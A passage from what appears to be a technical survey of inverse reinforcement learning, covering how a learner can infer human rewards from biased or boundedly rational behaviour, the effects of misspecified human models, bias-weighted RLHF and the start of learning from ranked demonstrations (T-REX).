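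The model also distinguishes two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A naive one expects to keep today's preferences, so they set out for a vegetarian café, pass a doughnut shop on the way and give in. A sophisticated one foresees the temptation and takes a longer route around the shop. If the naive walker ends up at a doughnut shop when an identical branch was closer to where they started, they were probably on their way somewhere else. A learner can therefore infer temptation from either route, but only if temptation is already among its hypotheses.

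Evans and colleagues also showed the same choices to human subjects. Like the model, the subjects explained the choices by systematic departures from optimal behaviour, and they seemed to allow for these departures when judging what the person making the choices liked. So the model captures some of how people interpret one another, whether or not those interpretations are correct.

### False beliefs, short plans and narrow attention

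Suppose the driver with the out-of-date map believes that each step on the main road leads to the office with probability 0.2, when the true probability is 0.75. With γ = 0.8, the driver expects the main road to cost 1/(1 − 0.8 × 0.8), or about 2.78, and so takes the lane, which costs 2.5. A learner that assumes the driver's beliefs are correct will infer from this choice that the lane costs at most 1.25 times as much as a step on the main road. If the learner knows what the driver believes, the upper limit rises to 2.78, which is consistent with the true ratio of 2.5.

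Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, proposed a way to learn such beliefs. They assume that a person acts nearly optimally in the world as the person imagines it. They first watch the person do tasks with known goals and search for the imagined dynamics that would explain the actions. They then use these dynamics to infer the person's goals on new tasks. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, this method inferred people's intentions more accurately. It also let a computer assist people by inferring what they were trying to achieve and choosing an action that would achieve it under the real dynamics. The tasks with known goals are essential, because the same behaviour could otherwise be explained by either unusual beliefs or unusual goals.

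People also make mistakes because they stop planning too early. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) models a person who searches a little way ahead, acts on the partial plan and then plans again. Such a person might use their only key on the wrong door and discover too late that they needed it elsewhere. The algorithm keeps many hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As it observes new actions, it extends the plans and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted those actions. It inferred goals more accurately than Bayesian IRL, including from attempts that failed or backtracked. However, it chooses from a given list of possible goals, which is easier than finding a reward function.

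A driver can also plan well with an incomplete picture of the road. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model someone who picks a set of objects to attend to and then plans as if nothing else existed. The probability of picking the set $C$ is

$$P(C) \propto e^{V(C) - |C| + H_\lambda(C)}.$$

Here $V(C)$ is how well the resulting plan works on the real road, $|C|$ is the number of objects the driver has to keep in mind, and $H_\lambda(C)$ is a bias towards or against certain kinds of object. For example, a driver from southern California might have a negative weight on ice and tend to overlook it.

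The researchers tried to recover these weights for 1,000 simulated drivers on a small grid, using 125 trajectories from each. They recovered the weights for ice and traffic cones well but had more trouble with parked cars. Drivers lost 100 points for hitting a parked car, so they usually attended to parked cars even when biased against doing so, and the bias had little effect on their behaviour. This suggests that, in general, the biases that would do the most harm are the hardest to detect because people compensate for them.

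Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether ordinary IRL could account for the bias through the reward. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, then used IRL to fit the behaviour with a bonus for driving on ice between cones, decision noise and a different discount factor. The simulated driver had crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted policy mostly crossed only the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This plausible set of rewards was therefore inadequate, though a more flexible reward could have come closer. Rawat and Rust point out that if the reward for each action is the logarithm of its observed probability, the model reproduces any observed choice probabilities exactly. However, such a reward can't be used to predict reliably what the driver would do after the ice melts.

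The method also works in more realistic traffic. In ten scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, Banerjee and colleagues hid some vehicles from a pretrained driving network to imitate a driver who had overlooked them. They then recovered three attention biases for 215 simulated drivers, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving from each. But they assumed the reward was known and inferred only the biases, and they did not estimate the biases of any human drivers.

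### What economists assume about beliefs

Economists have faced the same problem in their models of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust consider a world with four states and two actions in each. Complete knowledge of someone's behaviour there gives four numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. But by their count, the person's discount factor, rewards and beliefs about what follows each action contain 37 unknowns.

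The most common solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The analyst can then estimate those probabilities from data and infer only the rewards, usually with a discount factor chosen in advance. This assumption rules out the driver with the old map. Newer methods that never estimate the probabilities make the same assumption implicitly, because they learn from the transitions that occurred and treat them as the ones people expected.

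Even after settling beliefs and discounting, the analyst usually has to fix the reward of one action in every state. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, studied readers of serial fiction and set the reward for quitting at zero, which seems reasonable for someone who closes an app. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions about a new pricing scheme.

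When the reward is known, economists can infer beliefs instead. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2025), Anderson and colleagues assumed that a professional server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. This let them estimate what servers believed about their chances with each direction of serve, and they attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs. Their approach is close to what Reddy, Dragan and Levine did with known goals, and both are convincing because the goal is clear. Hardly anyone doubts that a professional wants to win, but we can't be as sure what someone wants from a record of their career choices or spending.

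Rawat and Rust concluded in August 2026 that relatively little work had yet been done on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality. They also noted that it is hard to tell whether a poor choice comes from an inability to optimise or from irrational beliefs.

### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

It would be natural to expect that a perfectly rational person is the easiest to learn from. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this is often false. They needed a common description of many different errors, and they got one by altering parts of the Bellman update, the calculation that a planner repeats until its values settle:

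$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

| Part of the update | Change | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Replace it with a Boltzmann average | Random mistakes |
| Transition probabilities | Raise them to a power and rescale | Too much or too little faith in one's control over events |
| Transition probabilities | Give more weight to good or bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
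| Reward | Compress large amounts and change the weight on losses | Insensitivity to scale, loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future reward | Use the larger of the two in place of the sum | Attention to the best moment only |
| Discounting | Lower γ, cut off the horizon or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

Each error has a parameter that sets its strength. The researchers generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and considered 64 possible reward functions in each. They simulated people with each error and gave the learner the correct model of that error. They then measured the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the final probability the learner gave to the true reward function, so lower is better.

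With 30-step trajectories, every type of error except reward distortion had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a rational person. A strong optimism bias gave the best results. Many other error strengths made inference worse, especially at the extremes. Because the comparison uses the best setting for each error, it shows that errors can help, but not whether the errors people actually make are of the helpful kind and strength.

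Errors can help a learner infer the reward, as the example of the driver on the way to work shows. A perfectly rational driver takes the main road whether the lane costs 2.5 or 5, so the learner can't tell which it is from their behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 takes the lane on 27% of mornings in the first case and about 5% in the second. A learner that knows β can therefore infer the cost of the mistake from how often the driver makes it. Chan and colleagues proved that in some environments rational behaviour contains no information about the reward, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely. This result applies to the full policy, however, and a learner may need many observations to estimate how often a rare mistake occurs.

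The same effect appeared in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge between two others. Drivers with a long planning horizon merged in much the same way under all four of the reward functions tested, but those with a short horizon tried to overtake by going off the road if they cared a lot about speed. This bad driving was informative because it varied with the driver's reward function. A learner that starts out considering the four rewards equally likely has a log loss of 1.386. Watching the drivers with the longest horizon reduced this only to 1.383, while watching those with the shortest reduced it to 0.690, about as much as ruling out two of the four rewards.

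All this depends on the learner having the right model. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with a learner that assumed every biased person was Boltzmann-rational, and it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. The example of Friday's reward shows how this can happen. With two equally likely reward functions, the prior has a log loss of 0.69. After three Fridays the Boltzmann learner is confident in the wrong reward function and gives the true one odds of 1 to 403, a log loss of 6.0.

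A rough model of the error may be enough to avoid this. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of error but had its strength wrong still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. A learner that modelled short-sightedness as a low discount factor also did better, even though the person had a cut-off horizon. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use the biases catalogued in psychology, many of which are described well but seldom with exact parameters.

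### Learning the planner

The researcher still has to know which error a person is making. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

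Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data, as a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Because of the no-free-lunch theorem, they had to add assumptions. The first was that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They admit this is a strong assumption, because people may have different rules of thumb for different tasks. The assumption also doesn't rule out an anti-rational planner. They addressed this problem in two ways, each leading to an algorithm.

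The first algorithm assumes that the person's reward is known for some tasks. It trains the planner on these tasks until the planner reproduces the person's behaviour. It then holds the planner fixed and adjusts the reward on the remaining tasks until the planner's output matches what the person did.

The second algorithm does not need known rewards, but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It generates artificial tasks, solves them optimally and trains the planner to imitate the solutions. It uses this planner to make a first estimate of the person's rewards, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. This is meant to let the planner learn the person's biases while staying close to its starting point.

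Both algorithms need a planner that gradient descent can adjust, and Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network. Ordinary value iteration repeats the Bellman update for every state. On a grid, the update for a square depends only on nearby squares, so it can be computed by a convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position. The network stacks ten of these updates and leaves their weights trainable. Gradient descent can then change how the network plans by adjusting the weights, and it can also adjust the reward.

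They tested the algorithms on random 14 × 14 mazes with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties, using 8,000 demonstrations from each of twelve simulated people. Six chose the best action according to their possibly biased plans, and the other six had the same plans with Boltzmann noise added. The score is the reward an optimal planner earns when it pursues the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The table shows the scores for eight of the simulated people and the average over all twelve.

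| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Planner learned, some rewards known | Planner learned, no rewards known | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive hyperbolic | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
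| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive hyperbolic, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Short-sighted, noisy | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions, optimality and Boltzmann rationality, mostly because it could handle both noisy and noise-free demonstrators. For the six demonstrators without noise, the first algorithm averaged 86.6%, the same as the network that assumed optimality. The clear gains from learning a bias came with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the first algorithm reached nearly 99%, compared with about 76% for the Boltzmann assumption.

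For the last column, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact, differentiable version of value iteration that assumed an optimal demonstrator. This averaged 95.8% for the demonstrators without noise, about nine points better than the learned planners, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. An imperfect network makes planning errors of its own, and gradient descent presumably distorts the reward to compensate for them when fitting it to someone's behaviour. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an imperfect network was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases.

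That conclusion holds for the demonstrators without noise, but the results for noisy demonstrators point the opposite way. With them, the exact planner averaged only 48%, and the first algorithm 92%. The exact planner's model of these people didn't allow for noise, and a fairer comparison would have included an exact planner that did. A learner can also score well by finding the square with the largest reward, which a biased person reveals if they eventually reach it. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the learner has learned the bias.

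When Shah and colleagues left out the second algorithm's initial training on optimal behaviour, its average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%, but it predicted behaviour better. When they moved the walls of the mazes and kept the rewards, this version predicted the optimal demonstrator's next move 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the version that had the initial training. The exact planner, which recovered the best rewards for that demonstrator, was right only 25.7% of the time. Prediction is a noisy measure here because several moves are often equally good. Still, the results clearly illustrate Christiano's point that an accurate model of what people do may be useless as a model of what they want.

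### Have better networks changed this?

Shah and colleagues expected their method to improve as differentiable planners did. Networks can now plan in richer settings than a 14 × 14 maze. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, used a pretrained driver in real traffic scenes. But that network supplied competent driving, while the researchers specified the form of the bias and left only three weights to infer. This is closer to the compromise Shah and colleagues recommended between flexible learning and known facts about human error than it is to learning a person's whole planner. It also avoids some of the difficulty of the earlier approach, because the network doesn't have to learn both how to plan and what mistakes a person makes from the same demonstrations.

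Language models offer another source of knowledge about human error, since they have read a great deal about it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use one to decide how far to trust each human judgement. Their setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and a language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. The usual Bradley–Terry formula has a single β for all comparisons. Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own:

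$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D_i)}}.$$

$D_i$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, θ is the threshold at which trust begins to fall, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and $k$ = 10, for instance, a choice with a 10% probability of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% probability gets 0.02. At the start of training, the first choice has about 55 times as much influence on the reward model as the second.

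The judge assesses both the question and the answer the person chose. In the well-known Linda problem, people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although the first can't be more probable than the second. If the method gave low weight to every answer to this question, it would lose the correct ones, which are especially valuable, so it keeps those at nearly full weight.

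Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 biases. They simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. After training with a fixed β of 1, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the correct answer only 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before this training. With a separate β for each comparison, it reached 67.6%. Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did about as badly as 1. On a much smaller set with 21 test questions, the method again beat the fixed values, but its improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

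These effects are large, but much of the information behind them comes from the judge. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four on which it was close to guessing. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where its verdicts were systematically reversed, and chose θ and $k$ by how well they separated correct from biased answers. Like the first algorithm of Shah and colleagues, the method needs some cases in which somebody already knows the right answer.

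This correction is also weaker than the one Evans and colleagues made. A low β treats a biased choice as noise and ignores it, whereas a model of hyperbolic discounting can use the choice as evidence about what the person wants. The method therefore needs some unbiased answers in the data, and it could not correct a mistake that everyone made every time. The trained model was right 82.7% of the time when the simulated people preferred the biased answer half the time, and 53.5% of the time when they preferred it five times out of six.

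The simulated labels don't show how well the judge would do with real annotators, whose biases can occur together and in questions that weren't written to provoke them. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but reply that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the question about Linda, which has a correct answer in probability theory, but a much weaker one for the evening doughnut, where no theorem settles whether the choice is a mistake.

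## How wrong can the model of the human be?

Chan and colleagues found that a roughly correct model of someone's errors can be good enough, while a badly wrong one can be worse than ignoring the behaviour. Outside very narrow tasks, every model of a person will be somewhat wrong, which researchers call misspecification. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a mostly accurate model of behaviour leads to a mostly accurate reward function. If it does, misspecification may be manageable, but if a slight error in the model can ruin the inferred reward, the problem may be insurmountable in practice. Mathematical results support both possibilities, and much of the difference between the results comes from how much the learner already knows about the reward.

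### Misreading what a person can do, knows and plans

Steinhardt and Evans, in a post in the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, describe several ways to misread a person. A learner may be wrong about which actions were available. If it assumes the driver could have taken a train that doesn't run on weekdays, it will infer that the driver dislikes trains. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic. It may also be unclear what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that labels the blow as a choice assumes that it reflects the pilot's values. The learner can't check this assumption because it never observes the mental process behind the blow.

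A learner can also be wrong about what the person knows. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. A learner that observes someone repeatedly forgetting their passwords might infer that the person intends to keep resetting them.

When people follow long-term plans, choosing the model that best predicts their behaviour may also mean choosing the wrong reward function. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A learner that infers the real goal could be right every time, but small mistakes about how the work leads to the goal could bring it below 99%. Steinhardt and Evans consider it reasonable to expect the second learner to predict better in the end,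 because knowing the goal also helps it predict the details of how the person works. But they note that in language modelling, models without grammatical structure had predicted the next word better than models built around it.

### A wrong discount factor

A single wrong number can distort the inferred reward. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.7 can have 1 unit of reward now or 2 units in three steps. The later reward is worth 0.7³ × 2, or about 0.69, to them now, so they take the 1 unit. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers that the later reward $R$ satisfies 0.95³ × $R$ < 1, which puts it below 1.17 instead of at 2. Seeing the person make the same choice again will not correct this error.

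Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar mistake. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. After six days, a learner that assumed she was optimal apart from random noise was very confident that she didn't care about the task. Another learner, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength, never became confident of this. Allowing for uncertainty also helps with the choice between 1 unit and 2. A learner that is unsure whether the discount factor is 0.7 or 0.95 can draw only the weaker but correct conclusion that the later reward is below about 2.9.

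### Which errors does each model tolerate?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) treats the question in general. It defines a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, much like Mindermann and Armstrong's planner. Let $g$ be the function that describes the real person and $f$ the one the learner assumes. A person whose true reward function is $R^*$ follows the policy $g(R^*)$. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward function $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. The model is misspecified if $f$ and $g$ differ.

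Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether $R_h$ is close enough to $R^*$. The weaker one requires both reward functions to have the same optimal policies in the given environment, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two reward functions meet the stricter standard exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping, and a redistribution of reward among the possible next states that leaves each action's average reward unchanged. Either standard divides the reward functions into equivalence classes, and the learner succeeds if $R_h$ is in the same class as $R^*$.

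The model $f$ is then robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

1. If $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent.
2. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent, so the learner would succeed if its model were correct.
3. The model $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can produce.
4. The functions $f$ and $g$ are not the same.

Under this definition, a model that satisfies the second condition tolerates exactly those people who always behave as it would predict for some reward function equivalent to their own. Skalse and Abate worked out who these people are for three common models: optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy. The last describes a person who maximises reward plus a weighted bonus for keeping their choices random.

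| Learner's model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann model is much more robust than the optimal one. If the driver takes the main road on 60% of mornings, the learner will identify it as the better route, even if the driver's lapses are unrelated to their consequences. The learner may still misjudge how much better the main road is. But the theorem requires the best action to be the most common one, so it doesn't cover many systematic errors. For example, it doesn't apply to the driver with the out-of-date map, who takes the worse route every morning.

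### Why the discount factor and the roads matter

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate proved this for any model in which potential shaping and the redistribution of reward do not affect behaviour, a condition that most natural models probably meet. The result for the discount factor also requires an environment where actions affect what happens next.

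The driver's roads show why. With γ = 0.8, a learner can't distinguish the original rewards from a version in which turning into the lane earns 7 and driving along it earns −12.5. This is potential shaping with a potential of 10 on the lane, and the lane route is worth −3 in both versions. But with γ = 0.7, the main road is better under the original rewards, at −1.85 compared with −2.75 for the lane. Under the shaped rewards, the lane is worth −1.75, so it is better than the main road. The two reward functions are equivalent only for someone who discounts at exactly the assumed rate.

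Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem through the redistribution of reward. Suppose a step on the main road earns 0 if it ends at the office and −4 if it ends in more traffic. If the chance of reaching the office is 0.75, the average reward is −1, as in the original table. If the chance is 0.2, the average is −3.2.

Skalse and Abate found the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, because researchers often choose this number somewhat arbitrarily. They note that the result requires the inferred reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one, and that a slightly wrong discount factor will presumably lead to similar policies. They also note that restricting the possible reward functions can remove the counterexamples. If only one transition carries any reward, for instance, a wrong discount factor may be harmless, but only because the discount factor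 no longer affects which policy is best.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

An all-or-nothing standard can't distinguish a small error from a disastrous one, so a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures how far the inferred reward function is from the true one. The ordinary distance between two lists of rewards is a poor measure. For the person with two buttons, rewards of 1 and 0 imply the same preference as rewards of 1,000 and 0, despite the large distance between them. Swapping rewards of 0.001 and 0 reverses the preference, yet the two lists are very close.

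They used a measure called STARC instead. For each reward function, it finds the smallest version that shaping and redistribution can produce, then rescales this to length 1. The distance between two reward functions is half the ordinary distance between their rescaled versions. It is at most 1, and it is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. In the button example, rewards of 1 and 1,000 for the first button are at distance 0, and the two tiny, opposite reward functions are at distance 1.

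Skalse and Abate used this measure to characterise how far behaviour may depart from the model before the error in the reward exceeds a given threshold. They concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. A simple case makes this plausible. If someone presses a on 50.1% of occasions, a Boltzmann learner infers that they prefer a. If a slight habit shifts this to 49.9%, the learner infers the opposite, and the distance between the two inferred rewards is 1. The mistake matters little if the person is nearly indifferent, but as with the driver who takes route A 80% of the time, the learner can't distinguish someone who cares little from someone who chooses carelessly.

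### When people don't discount exponentially

Even the correct model of a person's discounting may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership earns −1, exercising earns −16 and enjoying the benefits afterwards earns 30. A hyperbolic discounter divides these by 1, 2 and 3, so joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, compared with 0 for staying at home. At the gym the preference reverses, as it did with Friday's reward, because exercising is now worth −16 + 15 = −1. A naive person therefore joins and never exercises, a sophisticated one doesn't join, and a resolute one joins and exercises as planned.

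Now suppose we add 12 to the reward for buying the membership and subtract 24 from the reward for whatever the person does on arriving at the gym. A hyperbolic discounter deciding whether to join halves the 24, so the changes cancel. At the gym, both options are worse by the same amount, so neither the naive nor the sophisticated person behaves differently. But for a patient adviser who discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9, the value of joining and exercising falls from 8.9 to −0.7, and the adviser would now recommend staying at home.

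Skalse and Abate proved that this ambiguity is general. In nearly any environment where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, even unlimited data from a hyperbolic discounter fit several reward functions that have different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when the two kinds of discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away, and even then some environments have the same problem. The theorem is consistent with the success of Evans and colleagues with simulated hyperbolic discounters, because it allows every transition to have its own reward, whereas their learner was restricted to preferences for a few places to eat.

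### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they too began with a worst case. They measured the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log ratio of an action's probability under the person's real policy to its probability under the model, averaged over the person's actions. They proved that when actions are continuous, for any dataset there could be a person whose divergence from the model is arbitrarily small in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

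Hong and colleagues construct this person by starting with someone who behaves as the model predicts, then adding a strong attraction to tiny ranges of actions around the ones in the dataset. They consider this person unlikely, because the errors would have to line up with the data the learner happens to see.

They then proved that the error stays in proportion under two conditions. A single reward function must fit the behaviour best, and both the person's policy and the model must be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters $\theta$. Roughly, this means that as a reward rises, an action that has become less attractive doesn't become more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The bound is

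$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\tilde\theta$ holds the inferred parameters, $\theta^*$ the true ones, and $c$ measures how strongly log-concave the policies are. The right-hand side averages the model's error over the states the person visits. If the conditions hold, a better model of the person therefore gives a better guarantee on the reward.

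Skalse and Abate object that real problems usually violate the first condition, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when the second one holds. Hong and colleagues found a 3 × 3 grid that violates the second condition, where going up is the best move for low and high rewards but not for intermediate ones. Taken literally, the condition also fails wherever the reward doesn't affect the choice, as on the driver's main road, where there is no choice to make. The proof seems to need the condition to hold only on average over the data, which is more plausible.

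The bound can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. For the person choosing between 1 unit now and 2 later, that limit is about 133, although the divergence could not exceed 0.69 even for a model that gave the two actions equal probability. So the theorem shows that the error shrinks as the model improves, but not that a real model is good enough.

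The experiments are more encouraging. On small grids, the learner had to infer the reward for reaching a goal from the behaviour of simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the risk of slipping. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the learner had to infer the pad's position. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the human model.

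Hong and colleagues also collected games from 10 human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate the players and treated it as the true human policy. They gradually changed the learner's model of the human from a nearly optimal player to this policy, and the inferred position became more accurate as the model improved. This is evidence that real human errors need not have the worst-case form. But the learner had to infer only a single number, which left little room for the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's results.

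### Does a wrong reward matter if its best policy is good?

A wrong reward function may do no harm as long as the situation stays the same. The learner that assumed a discount factor of 0.95 is wrong about the later reward, but it takes the 1 unit now, as the person would. If the wait for the 2 units fell from three steps to one, the person would wait, because 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. A learner that had inferred a later reward of 1 would still take the unit now, because it would value waiting at only 0.95.

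Even in an unchanged environment, inferring the right optimal policy may not be enough. A learner that has inferred only the best route can't determine which route is second best, or how much is worth giving up to avoid a detour. These decisions depend on how the other policies rank. When the Boltzmann model is used to infer that ranking, the only error it tolerates is a wrong β. A wrong ranking also becomes more dangerous when a system optimises the inferred reward hard.

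The worst-case theorems rule out guarantees, but they don't show how often learners fail. Skalse and Abate's results still seem more worrying for practice than the worst case of Hong and colleagues, because they require only an ordinary mistake about discounting, not a person whose errors match the dataset. The mistake does damage if the learner then picks the wrong one of several reward functions that fit equally well. Its choice depends on its prior or tie-breaking rule, and a good prior may avoid most of the damage. Skalse and Abate allow for this by noting that if the true reward function probably belongs to some limited set, and the learner looks there first, the model only has to be robust within that set. Choosing the set is another normative assumption.

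An approximate human model is therefore easiest to justify when only a few quantities are unknown and the learner will act in much the same conditions as the person, and much harder when the reward function could be almost anything and has to guide behaviour in new environments.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Predicting behaviour in a new environment is difficult even when the observer knows the reward. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that chooses whichever action is best according to its internal model of the world. They assume that an observer can see the system's decisions, their outcomes and the utility it receives, and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment. The observer tries to predict what the system will do when something in that environment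 changes.

In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. In the original data, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 always succeeds and treatment 0 succeeds half the time. The system will now treat patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The data don't determine which treatment it will choose, because they don't show what it believes about the other 60%, whose blood pressure was never good. Under one internal model that fits all the observations, treatment 1's average success rate is higher by 0.6, and under another, treatment 0's is higher by 0.4.

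Bellot and colleagues derived the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. With two treatments and no further information about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment 0 if

$$P_1(\text{good pressure, success}) + P_0(\text{good pressure, failure}) > 1,$$

where $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the probabilities under each treatment. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer can't rule it out. With the same success rates, more than two thirds of patients would need to have had good blood pressure already. In general, prediction is easier when the new conditions were common in the old data. Bellot and colleagues also show that behaviour alone can't reveal whether a system believes its decisions are fair or harmful, and argue that this makes it important to design or infer the world models themselves.

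This uncertainty adds to the one Skalse and Abate describe. They assume that the learner knows how the environment works and ask what it can infer about the reward, while Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer knows the utility and ask what it can infer about beliefs. Someone watching a person usually isn't certain of either how the environment works or what the person's utility is.

Christiano's point that predicting behaviour is not enough to infer values also applies in new environments. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately across many conditions, but Steinhardt and Evans would still expect an AI system helping him not to offer him cigarettes at random moments.

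## Can flawed demonstrations reveal a reward that none of them achieves?

Flawed demonstrations can reveal such a reward if the learner also knows something about how flawed each one is. A learner given only one clumsy attempt ends up about as clumsy as the demonstrator. Two attempts of different quality give it more information, because whatever the better one has more of is probably something the demonstrator wants. Comparing them also rules out some rewards, such as zero everywhere, which would score both attempts equally. If the learner works out what separates a mediocre attempt from a poor one, it can go further in the same direction and do better than the best attempt it has seen.

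Information about the quality of the demonstrations has to come from outside the behaviour. Someone might rank them, label some as failures, or estimate how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum. These are all normative assumptions in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense, though most people would find them easier to supply than a theory of human error.

### From a ranking to a reward

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced an algorithm called T-REX that learns from ranked demonstrations. It works as follows for Atari video games:

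1. Someone ranks 12 demonstrations from worst to best, which gives 66 pairs.
2. The learner draws 6,000 pairs of short clips, each with one clip from a worse demonstration and one from a better demonstration. It labels the clip from the better demonstration as preferable.
3. A neural network assigns a reward to each observation, and the learner adds up the rewards over each clip. It adjusts the network until the preferable clips tend to have the higher totals.
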